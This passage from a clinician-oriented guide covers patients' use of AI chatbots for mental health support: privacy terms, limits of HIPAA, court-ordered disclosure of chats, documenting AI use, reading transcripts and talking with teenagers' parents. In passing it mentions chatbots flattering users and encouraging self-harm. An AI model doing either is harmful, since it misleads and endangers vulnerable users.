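Companies also change their terms. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude chats only if users opted in, but since then users have had to opt out, according to Wheeler (2025), *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on information shared there, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in November, that promise still covers medical records that users connect to ChatGPT, but OpenAI may now train on conversations *about* those records, depending on the user's settings. Advice based on the January rules would now be out of date, so it's safer for clinicians to check the settings with the patient than to recite the rules.

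### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, applies depends on who holds the information, regardless of how sensitive it is. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says that HIPAA covers health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process health data, and companies that handle health information for any of them. A patient who opens ChatGPT on their own phone is not dealing with any of these. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's health product.

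If a patient tells a psychiatrist that she has started cutting herself again, HIPAA protects the psychiatrist's note but not the chat where she typed the same sentence an hour earlier. HIPAA would probably protect the chat too if her hospital had hired a company to provide the chatbot, because the company would then be working on the hospital's behalf.

Other laws still apply. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and a federal rule requires most health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about data breaches. It is less clear whether that rule covers a general-purpose chatbot. In the European Union and the UK, data protection law gives users rights against the chatbot company directly, including a right to object to some uses of their data.

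IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looked at five new health products that companies launched within three months and found that all came with a promise of extra protection. That protection did not cover the health conversations people already have in ordinary chats, which are the ones patients usually describe to a therapist.

### What users believe about their privacy

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least monthly. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that seven participants thought HIPAA or similar rules protected their chats. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms included something equivalent. Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how companies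 store or use what they type, and 13 had never read a privacy policy.

The interviews show that some people hold the belief and how they came to it. But with only 21 participants, recruited through a paid research website, they can't show how common it is among patients. The interviews took place in 2024, and some users have probably become better informed since.

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) later asked 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support how privacy controls would affect their willingness to confide. Each person rated four of nine controls. Deleting conversations rated near the top and opting out of training near the bottom, partly because many people didn't understand what training involves. Among those shown each control, 46% had deleted an emotional conversation, but only 14% had opted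 out of training. The paper describes the less popular controls as reducing willingness to confide, but its statistical model compares them with deletion, so the results show only that people valued them less than deletion.

About 17% of respondents thought no control could really protect them. Others worried less about companies than about a partner or relative looking through their phone. For a patient living with a violent partner, this is the more urgent risk, and changing the training setting does not reduce it.

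In under a minute, a clinician can explain that a chatbot doesn't have a therapist's duty of confidentiality, that the patient can turn off training or use a temporary chat, and that it's wise to leave out names. Ten of the 21 people interviewed already disguised details or took other precautions. The clinician should also ask who else can open the patient's phone. This advice is based on the companies' published terms and on the law, but nobody has tested whether hearing it changes what patients share.

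### When a court wants the conversations

Courts have begun to treat chatbot conversations much like other documents. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) that prosecutors could read a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI platform. The defendant had argued that attorney-client privilege and the protection for material prepared for a lawsuit covered the exchanges. According to the law firm Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), one of the judge's reasons was that an AI tool has no law licence. Steptoe, another law firm, adds that the defendant had given up any expectation of confidentiality by using a public platform.

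The case wasn't about therapy, but US federal courts also recognise a privilege for confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist, which the Supreme Court established in 1996. ChatGPT has no therapist's licence either, so the same reasoning would probably defeat a patient's claim that a chat is privileged. Showing the chat to a real therapist probably wouldn't help, since handing an existing document to a lawyer doesn't normally make it privileged. But the privilege could well cover what the patient and therapist say to each other about the chat.

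A second ruling concerned the ChatGPT records of the teenager who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that eight victims died and 27 people were injured. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed on 3 December. She allowed narrow redactions, such as guidance on making weapons, and set 8 December for the release. The case is a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary patient's chats, because the public interest was exceptional and the press had already reported much of the content.

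Deletion isn't always final either. In 2025, during a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The company has since gone back to erasing deleted chats within 30 days. A patient in a lawsuit should ask a lawyer before deleting anything, because a court might treat the deletion as destroying evidence.

Governments have rarely obtained chats so far. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts out of hundreds of millions. These figures don't include private lawsuits, for which no comparable count exists. For most patients, a chat is more likely to reach a courtroom through a custody dispute or an injury claim than through a police investigation.

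### What to write in the record

HIPAA applies to a clinic's note about a patient's AI use, but it also lets clinics share records for treatment and billing without asking the patient each time, so the note may reach another doctor or an insurer. A parent with access to a teenager's online record may also see it.

Hudon and his co-authors consider the entry "uses ChatGPT" nearly useless. A clinician who reads it a year later can't tell whether the patient was writing job applications or talking to the chatbot through the night. If the patient now uses it for four hours a day, the note doesn't show whether that is new.

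*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* includes a four-sentence sample note about a patient who uses ChatGPT for one to two hours a day for emotional support and problem solving. The patient feels understood by it but does not describe preferring it to people. The patient reports no AI-related change in important beliefs or treatment decisions, and no use of AI for support with suicidal thoughts. The note also records better coping with anxiety and no perceived problems at work, at school or with other people. This gives a later clinician a baseline that would make it easy to notice a change if the same patient came back using the chatbot all night and avoiding friends.

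The sample note's sentence about suicide records that the patient hasn't used AI for support with suicidal thoughts, but a hurried reader in an emergency department might take it to mean that the patient has no suicidal thoughts. Hudon and his co-authors warn against this reading and want clinicians to assess and document suicide risk separately. The note also leaves out what the clinician advised and what the patient agreed to, which the next clinician will want to know.

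Kahlon and colleagues want a standard way to document AI use, partly because researchers can't otherwise measure how many patients use it or what happens to them. The Danish researchers who searched psychiatric notes for chatbot use had to look for more than 20 spellings. A fixed phrase such as "AI chatbot use" in the same part of each history would make such searches much easier. A tick-box alone would be a poor solution because it would record only the equivalent of "uses ChatGPT".

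Patients also have an interest in keeping intimate material out of a record that many people can search. The man with obsessive-compulsive disorder in the earlier example spent his nights asking a chatbot whether he had hit someone with his car. If his clinician wrote that down word for word, and he was later in a real accident, a lawyer might present the note as evidence of dangerous driving. The clinician could write this instead:

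> AI chatbot use: seeks reassurance about accidental harm for around three hours most nights and loses sleep. Began a month before leaving support group. Asked chatbot about stopping medication but still takes it. Denies suicidal thoughts when asked directly. Agreed to delay checking; review in two weeks.

The main record can include everything that affects treatment and leave out other personal details. If a therapist needs those details, US rules allow them to be kept in separate psychotherapy notes, and most disclosures of these notes require the patient's written permission. It takes very little time to tell the patient what will go in the main record and let them object to the wording.

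### Reading a transcript

A patient's prompts can point to a diagnosis, as in the earlier bipolar example, and can also show how the chatbot came to its answer. If a patient typed "list the signs that I'm bipolar", that wording shaped the reply. The prompts may also show what she left out, such as the steroid tablets she was taking at the time.

The simplest way to get consent is to let the patient keep hold of her phone, so she can choose a passage, read it aloud and stop when she likes. If she emails the conversation to the clinic instead, all of it may become part of her record, including private details she didn't mean to share, such as what she wrote about her marriage. The clinician can avoid this by reading the passage with her and then writing a short summary.

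Transcripts can also contain information about other people. Therapists routinely hear about patients' relatives, but a chat may include a sister's actual text messages, photograph or medical results, shared without her consent. Hudon and his co-authors suggest asking patients whether their conversations include identifiable or sensitive information about others. If they do, the clinician can keep those details out of the record and suggest that the patient leave them out of future chats.

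Chat logs can be too long for a clinician to read in full. The logs Torous described, from people who came to serious harm, averaged more than 5,000 messages. At ten seconds a message, reading 5,000 would take nearly 14 hours. A clinician might instead ask the patient for one exchange that helped, one that was upsetting, and the most recent one. Patients will leave things out when they choose, including any flattery they didn't notice.

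To summarise the rest with an AI system, the clinic would need an approved tool and the patient's agreement, because using a personal ChatGPT account would send the patient's information to another company without HIPAA's protection. Even with an approved tool, the summary could leave out an important line.

A therapist may also miss something dangerous in a long file. Imagine that a patient sends 300 pages on a Friday, and page 212 describes a plan to kill himself. He may believe that his therapist now knows about the plan, when the therapist has read only ten pages. They should agree beforehand how much the therapist will read and when, and that the patient will say anything urgent out loud or call a crisis line.

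If clinicians read something in a patient's chat that suggests danger, they need to ask the patient about it directly and assess the risk. If it suggests child abuse or a threat to someone else, the law may require them to report it or to protect the other person, and the rules vary by state and country. Clinicians should explain these limits on confidentiality before the patient opens the chat.

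The text of a chatbot conversation may be misleading on its own. One woman in Kwesi's interviews had the chatbot discuss her problems as if they belonged to a 65-year-old character in a book. A character who wants to die could therefore stand for the patient, while a violent character could just be part of a crime novel, and a clinician can only find out by asking.

### Choosing a response

Most of the advice on what to do next is professional judgement. Trials support some of the underlying treatments, but nobody has tested them as responses to a patient's chatbot use.

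| What the clinician learns | Reasonable response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Practical or occasional use, with no effect on sleep, relationships or treatment | None needed | Judgement |
| A diagnosis from a chatbot | Take the worry seriously, do a proper assessment, then explain what chatbots can't do | Expert advice from Kahlon and colleagues |
| Repeated reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive disorder | Explain the cycle and agree on ways to delay or limit the questions | Trials support therapy that includes resisting compulsions, but not with chatbots specifically |
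| A chatbot has influenced a decision about medication | Check what the patient is taking now and discuss the decision again | Ordinary good practice |
| Suicidal thoughts, threats of violence or possible delusions | Begin a standard risk or psychiatric assessment straight away | Established practice, whatever part the chatbot played |

Clinicians are often right to do nothing with the answer, though this may feel like neglect after a long conversation about AI. The student who uses a chatbot to prepare for her sessions doesn't need a plan. If her therapist gives her one anyway, she may learn to expect extra work whenever she mentions AI.

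When a change seems worthwhile, it should be small enough to check. The man with obsessive-compulsive disorder might agree to wait 20 minutes before asking the chatbot about a worry, and to leave his phone in the kitchen after midnight. Two weeks later, he and the clinician can see whether he is sleeping more and whether the urge to ask has weakened. If neither has changed, they can try something else. Kahlon and colleagues note that restricting use hasn't been shown to improve psychiatric outcomes, so the clinician should present the change as an experiment.

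A standard risk assessment covers the patient's current thoughts, any plan or intention, access to means, previous attempts, and what has kept the patient safe so far. A patient's chatbot use adds a few questions, such as what the chatbot said when the patient mentioned suicide and whether the patient followed its advice. If the patient and clinician then write a safety plan, it should name people and a crisis service. If the patient wants to include the chatbot, the clinician need not object as long as it isn't the only name on the list.

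### The patient who won't stop

Some patients will refuse to give up a chatbot they value. An adult who isn't in immediate danger is entitled to make that choice, and making treatment depend on stopping would probably backfire. Kahlon and colleagues describe an interview study in which some users felt rejected when a chatbot responded to their distress with a safety message, and one began to censor what they typed. A patient who gets an ultimatum may also start to censor what they tell the therapist, who would then lose the information that asking was supposed to provide.

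Bargaining over one particular use is usually more productive. A woman who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might keep doing so but agree to take questions about her lithium to a pharmacist. She and her therapist could also agree in advance on what would change her mind, such as missing work or cancelling on her sister twice in a month. She will find her own criteria harder to dismiss later than her therapist's.

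The clinician has less room to negotiate if the patient is becoming psychotic or the chatbot is encouraging her to harm herself. The clinician should then clearly advise her to stop or pause using the chatbot, involve someone she trusts if she agrees, and see her again soon, but usually can't make her stop. Treating the psychosis or suicidal crisis comes first, and she may be more willing to discuss the chatbot as she recovers.

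### When parents want to know

A mother whose 15-year-old talks to ChatGPT at night may ask the therapist what her daughter tells it. Confidentiality law for teenagers varies by place and age, so the therapist needs to know the local rules and explain them to mother and daughter at the start. Within those rules, the therapist can promise to tell the mother about serious danger but otherwise keep the conversations private.

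The therapist might first ask the daughter what she would be happy for her mother to hear. She may share more than either expected, for instance that she uses the chatbot when she can't sleep and mostly talks to it about friends. That would ease much of the mother's worry without giving her the transcript. If the daughter has described a plan to kill herself, the mother needs to know that day. Where possible, the daughter should be in the room and have some say in how her mother hears it.

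Parents and teenagers can also link their accounts under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026). The parent can then manage some settings and receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. Either can end the link at any time, and the system may miss a crisis, so the absence of an alert doesn't mean the teenager is safe. But linking accounts is less intrusive than reading every message, and the daughter is more likely to accept it.

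If the mother can read her daughter's notes online, a detailed entry about the chats would reveal what the therapist promised to keep confidential. Before writing one, the therapist should find out what parents can see and whether the clinic can restrict access to the note.
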